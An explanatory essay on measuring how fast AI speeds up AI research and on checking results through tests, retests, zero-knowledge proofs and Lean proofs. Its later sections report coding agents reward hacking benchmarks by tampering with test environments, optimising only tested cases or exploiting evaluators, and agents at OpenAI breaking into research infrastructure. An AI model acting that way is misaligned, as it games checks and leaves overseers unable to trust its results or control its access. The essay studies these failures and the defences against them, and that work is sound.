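The most thorough outside study of progress at an AI company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not request or receive access to try them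 (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026).

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. An index of this kind is needed because benchmarks wear out. Once models score near 100% on a test, it can no longer show improvement, and scores on its replacement are not comparable with the old ones. Epoch's index puts different tests on one scale by assuming that

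score of model *m* on benchmark *b* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*_b(*C*_m − *D*_b)))

Here *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Finding the values that best fit all the scores together makes it possible to compare two models with no benchmarks in common, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks.

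METR then compared how fast ability had risen at Anthropic before and after October 2025. The earlier period began in March 2024.

| Analysis | Rate since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from AECI | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR) |

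At 1.9 times its earlier rate, Anthropic made nearly two years' worth of progress in one year. Mowshowitz writes that the estimate was about 1.7 before it included the latest unreleased models, and that someone looking only at public models could still see a single jump in an otherwise unchanged trend.

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4, which would mean a 40% acceleration rather than a doubling. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make the comparison with them misleading.

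Even the main estimate describes a narrow kind of progress. The benchmarks consist of well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's caution that the acceleration may not extend to "messy" tasks. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated. The "twice as fast" figure also depends on the index's scale. A point on the index is not a fixed amount of research or usefulness, so measuring the same models' ability in other units could give a different ratio.

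### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. It is more confident in ruling out faster growth in compute as an explanation, because Anthropic's training compute did not grow faster than before. Factors other than AI probably contributed to the initial acceleration in late 2025.

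The 80% figure helps explain how METR's estimate of "about twice" and Anthropic's public statement in August that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", can both be true. METR compares the current pace with an earlier one, while Anthropic's statement compares it with what the pace would be without AI, as Benzinga (2026) reports. Suppose the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase. Without AI, the pace would be 1.2, so AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 2/1.2, or about 1.7. This calculation assumes that AI contributed little in the earlier period.

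Anthropic was less sure in private. According to Brinsa, Anthropic put the central estimate just below two in a confidential version of the August report and added that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated from that version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and concluded that the public report had understated the acceleration overall. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

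Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic was allowed to redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers go faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

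METR also disclosed reasons for caution about the process. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also depends on companies for access, and acknowledges that criticising redactions could reduce that access. These pressures would mostly push METR towards conclusions that Anthropic liked, but METR contradicted Anthropic's public report.

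The result surprised some informed people. Mowshowitz notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers the finding significant despite its limits, partly because METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though Anthropic's researchers spoke of "signs of life".

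### Two other readings of the same trend

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist objects that Anthropic's models may have started improving about twice as fast in late 2025 because the company got the benefits of reasoning training a year after OpenAI, not because of AI assistance. OpenAI's models sped up by a similar amount in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to work through problems before answering. Nobody credited coding agents for that speedup, because they were not good enough yet. Anthropic's trend shows no such change in 2024. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, the best models overall should now be improving at four times the original rate, and they are not.

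An Epoch AI analysis published in April makes this more plausible. It found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures. All three focus on programming and mathematics, where companies have concentrated their training and programs can check answers easily. The fourth measure, which allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had little data from before reasoning models.

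METR's finding about compute does not rule out this explanation. A company can move computing power from general training to reinforcement learning without its total computing power growing any faster. However, METR saw internal data on both kinds of training, so its 80% figure may rest on good evidence that it could not publish. Future data should help show which explanation is right. If a new training method caused the change, Anthropic's progress should continue at roughly its new, constant rate. If AI is speeding up AI development, the rate should keep rising.

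For a second reading, *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew METR's chart with different trend lines, including one that jumps at the arrival of Mythos, a family of models larger than Anthropic's previous largest, Opus. METR rejects the idea that the data show only a single jump, but dprkay found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits quite well. That would still be an acceleration, though smaller than METR's main estimate.

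Pretraining loss might help, because it does not depend on benchmarks or their choice of test questions. It measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning, much like the bits per byte in Karpathy's loop. In December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's history of pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, after OpenAI had published its own. But this measure misses everything that reinforcement learning adds, and nostalgebraist thinks the acceleration came from reinforcement learning.

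### Google DeepMind's steady trend

Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) that Google DeepMind had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal capability index had kept rising at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but Google DeepMind attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

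The message seemed to change a few weeks later. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because AI can contribute a large share of a company's progress without making that progress faster than before. If improvements get harder to find each year, a company may need more and more help from AI just to maintain its old rate. Its progress would then be no faster than the year before, but might be much faster than it would have been without AI. Kavukcuoglu may also have had newer models in mind, but an executive's remark in an interview is weaker evidence than an index the company has tracked over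 time, and it does not show that the index has started to rise faster.

The difference between Google DeepMind and Anthropic could also be real. The companies may use agents differently or be at different points in adopting reasoning training. They also use different indices, so the choice of tests may partly explain why the rate held steady on one and doubled on the other.

### Felt and measured speed

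Asking researchers how much faster AI makes them is unreliable because people are poor judges of it. The best-known evidence is a trial that Joel Becker, Nate Rush and colleagues at METR published in July 2025. They recruited 16 experienced developers, who listed 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well. For each task, the researchers randomly chose whether the developer could use AI tools. Random assignment matters because developers who are free to choose may use AI on the easier tasks, which would make the tools look better than they are.

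Developers took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% interval: 2% to 39%). They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after finishing, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

The 19% slowdown is now mainly of historical interest, because the tools dated from early 2025, agents have improved greatly since, and the developers knew their projects unusually well. The gap between perceived and measured speed will probably last longer, because it depends on how people perceive their work. An agent can make work feel faster by removing the tedious parts, even if the person then spends the saved time writing instructions, waiting and fixing mistakes.

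METR (2026), a progress report from February, covers a larger follow-up that began in August 2025. Developers from the original trial finished tasks about 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. Newly recruited developers finished about 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. Neither result rules out zero effect, but both probably understate the benefit. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. The tasks on which AI helped most were therefore the most likely to be missing, and METR decided to change the study's design.

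This history explains why METR gives little weight to staff surveys. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) objected to a survey about model use because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and because accurate answers are known to be hard to get. A later Anthropic survey suggested that Mythos had made employees four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked Anthropic to reveal the question and how long people had spent answering it. Even an accurate answer would concern individual productivity, which can quadruple without the company improving its models four times as fast.

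### What a controlled experiment would need

None of the 2026 company figures comes from a controlled experiment. Each company compares itself with its own past, and much besides the agents changed in the meantime. At OpenAI, for example, agents broke into the research infrastructure, and on 20 July the company shut down the service that runs its training environments, later restoring it with tight restrictions. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. New security rules in August then cut the computing power for its Astra models by a further 59.2% within a week, though researchers moved most of it to other models. Experiments per researcher reached a record that same month. No one can tell from these data how many experiments researchers would have run in August without agents, or without the restrictions.

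A controlled experiment would randomly assign similar teams to work with or without agents. Both groups would need the same computing power, because extra experiments might otherwise only reflect extra hardware. The organisers would also have to choose a measure of research output in advance, such as the number of improvements that survive an independent retest by people who don't know which group produced them. Counting lines of code would favour the agents whether or not the code was useful. The trial would need to run for months, because a bad choice of research direction can take that long to show.

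A trial would not have to be large to detect the biggest claimed effects. If the standard deviation in output between teams is half the average, the usual formulas give at least an 80% chance of detecting a doubling with about six teams in each group. Detecting a 20% gain would take about 100 teams in each group. A large AI company could run the smaller trial but probably not the larger one.

The practical problems with such a trial are harder than the statistical ones. A company in a close race will not want half its teams to give up agents for months, and METR's follow-up shows that workers may refuse too. Teams also share code and results, so those without agents would benefit from the other teams' agents, and the trial would underestimate the agents' effect. A more realistic trial might, for example, give a new model to randomly chosen teams a few weeks before the rest, but this would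 measure the new model's advantage over the old one instead of the full effect of AI.

Even a perfect trial of this kind would measure only research output. A company has only one best model at a time, and all its teams contribute to it, so there is no second copy of the company to serve as a control. Estimates of how much AI speeds up the whole field will therefore still depend on trend lines like METR's and on judgement about what would have happened without AI.

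## Checking results by running tests

Passing a test shows that a candidate worked on the inputs that were tried. How well the result predicts performance on other inputs depends on where the test inputs came from, especially on whether the people or agents submitting the candidate could influence them. For example, the quantum circuit contest ECDSA.Fail has a stricter evaluator than most. July's best circuit still passed every official test and later failed on about one in 500 new inputs.

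### What the ECDSA.Fail evaluator checks

An ordinary computer usually can't simulate a circuit with a thousand qubits, because a general quantum circuit can turn a single bit pattern into a superposition of up to 2^*m* patterns on *m* qubits. The contest avoids this problem by accepting only circuits written in kickmix, a restricted language that Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues defined in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026).

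A kickmix circuit can turn one bit pattern into another, flip the sign (the *phase*) attached to a pattern, or measure a scratch qubit and correct the side effects. None of these operations turns one pattern into a mixture of several, so a simulator only has to track the current bits and a sign. The main restriction is on the Hadamard gate, which turns a 0 into an equal mixture of 0 and 1. Toffoli and Hadamard gates together are enough to build any quantum computation, and nobody knows an efficient way to check arbitrary quantum computations on an ordinary computer. Kickmix therefore allows a Hadamard only as part of a measurement that immediately destroys the qubit.

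Testing one pattern at a time makes sense because quantum operations are linear. A circuit that handles every pattern correctly also handles any superposition of them correctly, provided it leaves no trace of which pattern it processed. Long and colleagues describe three checks that the evaluator makes on every input.

| Check | Requirement | Consequence of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The result is the correct sum of the two points | The circuit computes the wrong function |
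| Scratch memory | Every scratch qubit is back at 0 | Leftover values stay entangled with the result and destroy interference |
| Phase | No leftover sign depends on the input | The output looks right, but the patterns interfere wrongly |

Shor's algorithm relies on interference between patterns, so a circuit that gives the right output every time can still be useless for it. Suppose a scratch qubit holds *a* AND *b*. To clear it, designers can save gates by measuring it instead of running the calculation backwards. Half the time, the measurement also flips the sign of every pattern in which *a* and *b* are both 1, and the circuit has to flip those signs back. If it doesn't, the output bits are still correct, so a test that checks only those bits would miss the error.

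In tests for their companion paper, Long and colleagues found that the original ping-pong circuit failed on 10 of 16,384 inputs. For two of those inputs, the circuit produced the right output and left the scratch memory clean, and only the phase check detected the failure.

### What 9,024 clean tests would normally show

The evaluator tests each circuit on 9,024 inputs and rejects it if any of the three checks fails even once. If a circuit fails on a fraction ε of all inputs, and the test inputs are random and independent, then the chance of a clean pass is

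(1 − ε)^9,024

This equals 5% when ε is about 0.033%, or one input in 3,000. A circuit with a higher error rate would pass less than 5% of the time, so a clean pass would normally give us 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.033%. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives approximately the same bound.

The best July circuit passed all 9,024 tests. But when Long and colleagues ran it on 100,000 inputs generated independently of the circuit, it failed on 0.192% of them, nearly six times the bound. At that rate, 9,024 inputs generated the same way should produce about 17 failures, so chance cannot plausibly explain why the original tests produced none.

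### Trying variants until one passes

The evaluator computes the official inputs from the circuit itself, using a *hash function*, which turns any file into a string of apparently random bits. Nobody can know the inputs until the circuit is final, and even the smallest edit produces a completely new set. If the organisers had published a fixed list of inputs, entrants could have tailored their circuits to it.

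However, some edits, such as flipping a qubit twice, change the file without changing what the circuit does. The contest's code sets aside 96 operations for these double flips, and together they encode a 48-bit number. Every circuit therefore has 2⁴⁸ (about 280 trillion) equivalent variants, each with its own test set. Entrants could run the evaluator themselves on one variant after another, then submit one that passed.

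With an error rate of 0.192%, about one variant in 34 million passes. Most bad variants fail early, so an entrant who drops each variant at its first failure needs only about 520 inputs per variant. The search then takes 18 billion test runs in total, instead of the 300 billion that complete tests would take.

How much a clean pass shows depends on how many variants the entrant tried. With *k* variants, the chance that at least one passes is at most *k*(1 − ε)^9,024. Setting this equal to 5% gives ε ≈ ln(20*k*)/9,024.

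| Variants tried | Upper bound on the error rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.033% |
| 1,000 | 0.11% |
| 1 million | 0.19% |
| 34 million | 0.23% |
| 280 trillion (every 48-bit number) | 0.40% |
| 2¹²⁸ (far beyond any computer) | 1.0% |

The bound rises slowly because a clean pass becomes exponentially rarer as the error rate increases. Getting a circuit with a 1% error rate through all 9,024 tests would take about 2¹³¹ attempts on average, which is not feasible. The evaluator therefore guarantees that an accepted circuit works on more than 99% of random inputs, but not on the 99.97% that a reader might infer from a clean pass.

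Entrants could also use the search to improve their score. Since the score counts only the Toffoli gates that run, a lucky test set can lower it without any change to the circuit's design. Of 400 accepted changes that Long and colleagues classified, 19 mainly swapped the test set, and about half of the changes they audited combined a new test set with a real modification. Entrants did this openly, and Long and colleagues include it as a step in the general workflow they drew from the contest.

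### Whether the hidden errors matter

The hidden errors matter very little for the main result. Babbush and colleagues explain that if 1% of the points in the superposition are wrong, Shor's algorithm fails at most 1% of the time, and the attacker can run it again. Dividing the July circuit's score by its success rate raises it from 1.496 billion to 1.499 billion, which hardly affects the 86% improvement.

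Small increases in the error rate matter more when gains are small, and during the contest's plateau a typical gain was about 0.05%. If an edit raises the error rate of each of the attack's 28 additions by 0.01 percentage points, the failure rate of the whole attack can rise by up to 0.28 percentage points, and the attacker then needs roughly 0.28% more runs on average. If that edit lowered the score by only 0.05%, the attack would need more resources overall.

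This seems to have happened at least occasionally. Long and colleagues reran 42 accepted circuits from different stages of the contest on the same 50,000 inputs. When they estimated the errors over all 28 additions, some of the apparent improvements shrank or reversed. They call this estimate illustrative because it assumes the points in a real attack behave like random test inputs.

### Retesting on fresh inputs

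The simple calculation is valid again for an independent retest, because nobody has selected the circuit for passing that test. The companion paper is a good model of how to do one. Long and colleagues first compared five versions of the ping-pong circuit on 16,384 inputs reserved for tuning. As they added rounds and widened the registers, the number of failures fell from ten to zero. They chose the version with no failures, which they call "conservative".

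That version was chosen because it had shown zero errors, so that result could not be used to estimate its error rate. The researchers therefore froze the circuits, the program that feeds them inputs and the analysis scripts before generating 100,000 new inputs, which they gave to every circuit. All three circuits include the table lookup that a real attack needs.

| Circuit | Failures in 100,000 | Qubits × Toffoli gates (billions) |
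|---|---|---|
| Jump-2 (adapted from the best July circuit) | 215 | 1.770 |
| Ping-pong, original | 39 | 1.509 |
| Ping-pong, conservative | 0 | 1.744 |

The Jump-2 result is close to the 0.192% from the earlier test, and the difference is about what chance would produce. For the conservative circuit, finding no failures in 100,000 tests puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 0.003% with 95% confidence, one-eleventh of the bound from 9,024 tests without a failure.

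The retest also shrinks the ping-pong circuit's lead over Jump-2. The original version beats Jump-2 by 15% on the score, but the conservative version beats it by only 1.5%. Part of the original's advantage came from tolerating more errors. The conservative circuit still uses slightly fewer resources than Jump-2 and is far more reliable, so the ping-pong method looks like a real improvement. Long and colleagues did not tune Jump-2 in the same way, and a tuned version might narrow the reliability gap but use more resources.

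Passing a retest gives little evidence about how a circuit handles unusual inputs. Long and colleagues tested the repaired ping-pong circuit, which runs 768 rounds, on another 100,000 fresh inputs and again found no failures. They had run the underlying method on ten million random numbers, and none needed more than 743 rounds. But the number 3 needs 1,135 rounds, and 2²⁵⁵ needs 1,239. When they built six pairs of points from numbers that break the circuit's limits, a version of the repaired circuit with a smaller lookup table gave wrong answers on all six.

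Random testing would almost never find these cases, and an attack on a random key would rarely encounter them if its intermediate points were spread evenly over the curve. But right after the first table lookup, the circuit's running total can be only one of 65,536 points, so a failure rate measured on points from the whole curve may not apply. Covering every input would require a formal proof rather than a larger sample.

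### The best of many noisy runs

In the contest, each test gave a pass or a fail. Most research loops instead compare noisy scores, such as a model's accuracy after training, which varies with the random seed. Choosing the run with the best score then favours lucky runs, much as searching for the variant that scores best on a test set favours lucky variants.

Suppose 20 training runs are equally good and their scores follow a normal distribution. The chance that all 20 score less than *x* standard deviations above the mean is Φ(*x*)²⁰, where Φ(*x*) is the chance for a single run. This probability reaches one half at *x* ≈ 1.8, and the best score is on average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. This average is 1.2 standard deviations for 5 runs, 2.5 for 100, and 3.1 for 700, which is roughly the number of changes Karpathy's agent tried in two days.

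If a method scores 50 points on average and single runs vary with a standard deviation of 2, the best of 20 runs will score about 53.7. Compared with a baseline run once, this looks like a gain of nearly four points. There is a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 runs beats the mean by enough to pass a one-sided significance test at the 5% level.

Candidates in a real search are not all equally good, so some of the winner's lead is usually genuine. If true quality varies between candidates with standard deviation τ, and noise adds a standard deviation of σ, then under normal distributions the genuine share of the winner's lead is on average

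τ² / (τ² + σ²)

When quality and noise vary equally, half of the lead is real. In a mature project where every remaining idea helps only slightly, quality varies little (τ is small), so most of the lead is luck. The same amount of noise therefore makes a lead less reliable late in a search than early on, when changes have larger effects.

### Ways to correct for selection

Retesting only the winning method is usually the remedy that takes the least computation. In the example above, the researcher could run the chosen method ten more times with new seeds and ignore the original result of 53.7. The average of the new runs would be close to 50, with a standard error of about 0.6 points. These runs would take half as much computation as the original search and eliminate the bias.

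Researchers can use fresh data for an independent check only once. If they adjust the method after a disappointing result and retest it on the same data, those data have become part of the search. Long and colleagues avoided this by generating new inputs to test the repaired circuit instead of reusing the first 100,000.

Repeating every run during the search also reduces the bias, but doesn't eliminate it. Averaging four runs per candidate halves the noise, so the best of 20 equally good candidates scores 1.9 points above the mean instead of 3.7, but this takes four times as much computation. When a search is computationally demanding, it generally makes more sense to run each candidate once and repeat runs only for a few finalists.

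A limit on attempts works only if it covers every use of the test data. In ECDSA.Fail, a cap on submissions would have achieved little by itself, because entrants could search for a favourable test set on their own machines. The organisers could instead have chosen the inputs at random after receiving each circuit. A circuit with an error rate of 0.192% would then have had a one in 34 million chance of passing per submission. Even if all 826 submissions logged by 26 July had been such circuits, the chance of at least one passing would have been about one in 41,000. Publishing the random seed after each decision would still have let everyone reproduce the result.

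That ban on all failures would have had its own drawback. Shor's algorithm tolerates a few errors, so the ban would have pushed entrants to use more qubits and gates for reliability that an attacker may not need. A fairer score might allow failures but penalize them, for example by dividing by the measured success rate.

When nobody can rerun the test, the best substitute is a complete record of attempts. If an entrant had reported trying 34 million variants, readers could have calculated an upper bound of 0.23%, not far above the 0.192% that the retest later found. Readers can't do this with the contest's archive because it leaves out the searches people ran privately. The InnovationEval write-ups were misleading for the same reason, since they played down or left out repeated training runs.

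### When agents exploit the benchmark

A worthless result can pass a test by chance, or because the agent exploited a weakness in the test, which is a form of reward hacking. Benchmarks that measure code speed are especially vulnerable because the agent often controls the program that the evaluator times.

The GSO benchmark tests how well models can speed up real software. A solution counts if the software still passes its tests and reaches at least 95% of a human expert's speed-up. *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them*, an account by the benchmark's maintainers, reports that about 30% of solutions were reward hacks, and that 18% of attempts were hacks that passed the correctness tests. Some hacks interfered with the test environment. Others sped up only the cases that the tests covered, or removed features that the tests did not use.

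The demanding speed target filtered out most hacks, but 1% to 5% of attempts still succeeded through one. The maintainers therefore added a second check, in which a language model compares each solution that passes the tests with the expert's solution and a written list of what counts as cheating. The check runs several times and uses the majority verdict. The leaderboard can now show scores adjusted for hacks, and the adjustment moved OpenAI's o3 from second to sixth.

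The repair seems useful but not final. The maintainers confirmed hundreds of hacks by hand to tune the second check, which is some evidence that its results are sensible. They also acknowledge that it can be surprisingly hard to tell a hack from a clever optimisation, and they expect better models to find subtler exploits. The models in this study are now old, so the percentages don't describe current agents.

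Some false results are easier to rule out because they are physically impossible. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to another code-speed benchmark, gives the example of multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, which takes about 137 billion arithmetic operations. An Nvidia H100 processor can perform at most 990 trillion such operations a second, so if a program appears to finish in under about 0.14 milliseconds, either it has not done the work or the timer is wrong. The lab also lengthened many tasks that had taken only microseconds, because the time needed to launch a program had hidden real differences in speed. It still recommends inspecting every high-scoring program, because new exploits appear after it fixes the old ones.

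Competitions face the same problem when their evaluation code is public. Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues added integrity checks to live contests after finding several exploits that got past the evaluator, including some with physically impossible scores (*We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*).

Longer searches seem to make the problem worse. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* analysed thousands of runs in which agents could see one set of tests but not a second, hidden set. On KernelBench, 73.8% of the optimisations improved the visible score but not the hidden one. On ALE-Bench, a benchmark of algorithm problems, 46.8% did. The share rose from 26.4% after 10 optimisation steps to 57.8% after 100.

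The study calls all of these cases reward hacking, but its measure would also count ordinary overfitting and lucky measurements, so the percentages are not rates of deliberate cheating. The distinction matters less to someone deciding whether to use the code, because in each case the visible gain did not carry over. Asking the agents to criticise their own work reduced the problem on KernelBench by 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases, but had no consistent effect on ALE-Bench and sometimes made the problem worse. Hidden tests are a more dependable safeguard, as long as the agents don't see the results often enough to optimise for them too.

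### Proving a test run without showing the circuit

Outsiders could not retest Google's circuits because the company had withheld them. Google intended its zero-knowledge proof to replace a public test run. Babbush and Neven wanted outsiders to be able to check the figures partly because unsupported estimates could themselves damage confidence in cryptocurrencies.

For example, suppose a program reads two secret numbers, adds them and publishes the total. Someone runs it on 2 and 3 and produces a proof that the program finished with the result 5. Anyone can check the proof without learning whether the secret numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

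In Google's case, the secret input was the circuit, and the program was a simulator with a set of tests. Babbush and colleagues describe what the program does:

1. It computes a hash of the circuit and publishes it, so that Google can't later claim to have meant a different circuit.
2. It generates 9,024 test inputs from the circuit, by the method that ECDSA.Fail later adopted.
3. It simulates the circuit on every input and stops with an error if any result is wrong.
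4. It counts the qubits and gates, and stops if either count exceeds the published limit.

The program runs inside a virtual machine that records the state of its processor at every step. The proof system expresses the rules for moving from one step to the next as equations, and the final proof shows that the recorded states satisfy them. If the proof system is sound, someone who skipped a test or changed a gate count could not feasibly produce a valid proof.

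The proof for the smaller circuit therefore shows that Google had a circuit with a particular hash, at most 1,175 qubits and an average of at most 2.7 million executed Toffoli gates, and that this circuit added points correctly on all 9,024 inputs. The proof does not cover the full attack, whose figures Google calculated separately. If each addition also needs about 0.2 million gates for a table lookup, 28 additions take 81 million gates, which is within the announced limit of 90 million.

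The proof also does not show how many variants Google tried. Babbush and colleagues chose the number of tests with this in mind. They claim only that the circuit works on at least 99% of inputs, which holds however many variants anyone could realistically have tried. The true error rate may be far lower, but outsiders cannot measure it without the circuit. A retest of the conservative ping-pong circuit, which is public, lowered the upper bound on its error rate to 0.003%.

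All of this depends on the checking program being correct. Two weeks after Google's announcement, Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* revealed that the security company had forged such a proof by exploiting bugs in Google's checking program. Google then fixed the bugs. The forgery did not disprove Google's claim, but it showed that a valid proof was not enough to establish the claim until someone had examined the checking program.

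Trail of Bits concludes that zero-knowledge proofs redistribute trust but do not eliminate it. Instead of taking the word of Google's quantum researchers, readers have to rely on programming languages, compilers and cryptography. The proof system Google used depends on elliptic curves, so a large enough quantum computer could forge the proof. Schrottenloher has since published circuits of similar size that anyone can inspect, which gives readers a more direct reason to believe Google's figures.

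## Checking results with computer-verified proofs

A proof covers every case, even when there are infinitely many, so it can rule out the rare failures that random tests of the ping-pong circuit miss. But people and AI systems can both make mistakes in proofs. A *formal proof* spells out every step in enough detail for a small trusted program to check it. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes this check as exhaustive, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

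### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language and *proof assistant*, a program for writing and checking formal proofs. A Lean project starts with definitions, which fix the meaning of terms such as "prime number". A formal statement uses those terms to make a precise claim, and a proof derives the claim from the definitions, earlier theorems and a few axioms. Many of the definitions come from Mathlib, a large library that human experts have checked.

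Lean treats a statement as a data type and a proof as a piece of data of that type. Suppose *h* proves "if 6 is even, then 36 is even" and *k* proves "6 is even". Applying *h* to *k* gives a proof that 36 is even. If *k* proved "8 is even" instead, the types would not match and Lean would reject the step. A long proof consists of many steps like this.

People and agents rarely write all these steps themselves. They use programs called *tactics*, which fill in the details and produce a complete proof object. A small component called the *kernel* then checks that object. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a mistake in a tactic cannot make a false theorem pass, because the kernel checks whatever the tactic produces. The same is true of a mistake by a language model. *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes by Freer and Subramanian (2026), calls this design a natural fit for AI-assisted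 mathematics, since only the kernel has to be trustworthy. A model can fail hundreds of times before it finds a proof that the kernel accepts.

### A correct proof of an empty theorem

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author thinks it means. Here is a short example:

```
def IsPrime (n : Nat) : Prop :=
  1 < n ∧ ∀ d : Nat, d ∣ n → d = n

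theorem prime_add_two (p : Nat) (h : IsPrime p) :
    IsPrime (p + 2) := by
  have h1 : 1 = p := h.2 1 (Nat.one_dvd p)
  have h2 : 1 < p := h.1
  exfalso
  omega
```

The proof is correct, but in English the theorem appears to be "if *p* is prime, then *p* + 2 is prime", which is false because 7 is prime and 9 is not.

A prime is a number greater than 1 whose only divisors are 1 and itself, but this definition mistakenly requires every divisor of *n* to equal *n*. Since 1 divides every number, no number greater than 1 qualifies. The proof therefore derives both 1 = *p* and 1 < *p*, and anything follows from a contradiction. The theorem is true of every "prime" in this sense because there are none. An easy way to catch the mistake is to ask for a proof that 2 is prime, which is impossible under this definition.

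A finished proof is some evidence that the statement is right, because a mistake that makes the statement false also makes it impossible to prove. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena. He writes down a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that accidentally allows zero. This version is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so nobody can prove it. But a finished proof doesn't rule out mistakes that make the statement weaker than intended or empty.

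Buzzard applies this reasoning to the classification of finite simple groups, a famously long theorem that the company Axiom has formally proved. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and he has met nobody who claims to have carefully checked all the definitions that matter. He considers the proof the strongest evidence that the definitions are correct. This makes sense for a theorem that, unlike `prime_add_two`, lists every object of some kind, because a wrongly defined entry would probably leave a real object off the list and make the theorem false.

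### What people still have to check

Buzzard recommends asking four questions about any result advertised as checked in Lean. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* summarises them: whether the formal statement matches the claim, whether the code compiles, which axioms it uses, and whether a second kernel also accepts the proof.

Even compiling the code can be difficult. When Anthropic formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, it produced 13 million lines of code, and Buzzard's computer ran out of memory while compiling them. He could check that the project compiled only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

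The axioms matter because an author can add new ones, and anyone who assumes that 1 = 2 can prove anything. Mathematicians normally accept Lean's three standard axioms. One treats two statements that imply each other as equal, another lets mathematicians group equivalent objects together, and the third is a version of the axiom of choice. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and the list also shows whether the proof uses `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof. A tool called Comparator automates this check. The user supplies a short file containing the statement and a list of permitted axioms, and Comparator tests whether a submitted project proves exactly that statement using only those axioms.

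In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny wrote one honest Lean file and six misleading ones to show which problems each check catches. All seven compile, even though five of the misleading files appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5 and the other treats 1 as prime.

| Trick | Files | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading definition or type | 3 | Reading the statement and definitions |
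| Extra axiom or placeholder | 2 | Listing the axioms |
| Skipping the kernel | 1 | Running the proof through the kernel again |

The kernel can also have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start from any positive whole number and keep halving even numbers and replacing each odd number *n* with 3*n* + 1, you always reach 1. Lean's creator explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) that the proof exploited a missing check in the kernel that made it possible to prove any statement. The Lean team had a fix ready an hour after receiving a minimal example of the bug.

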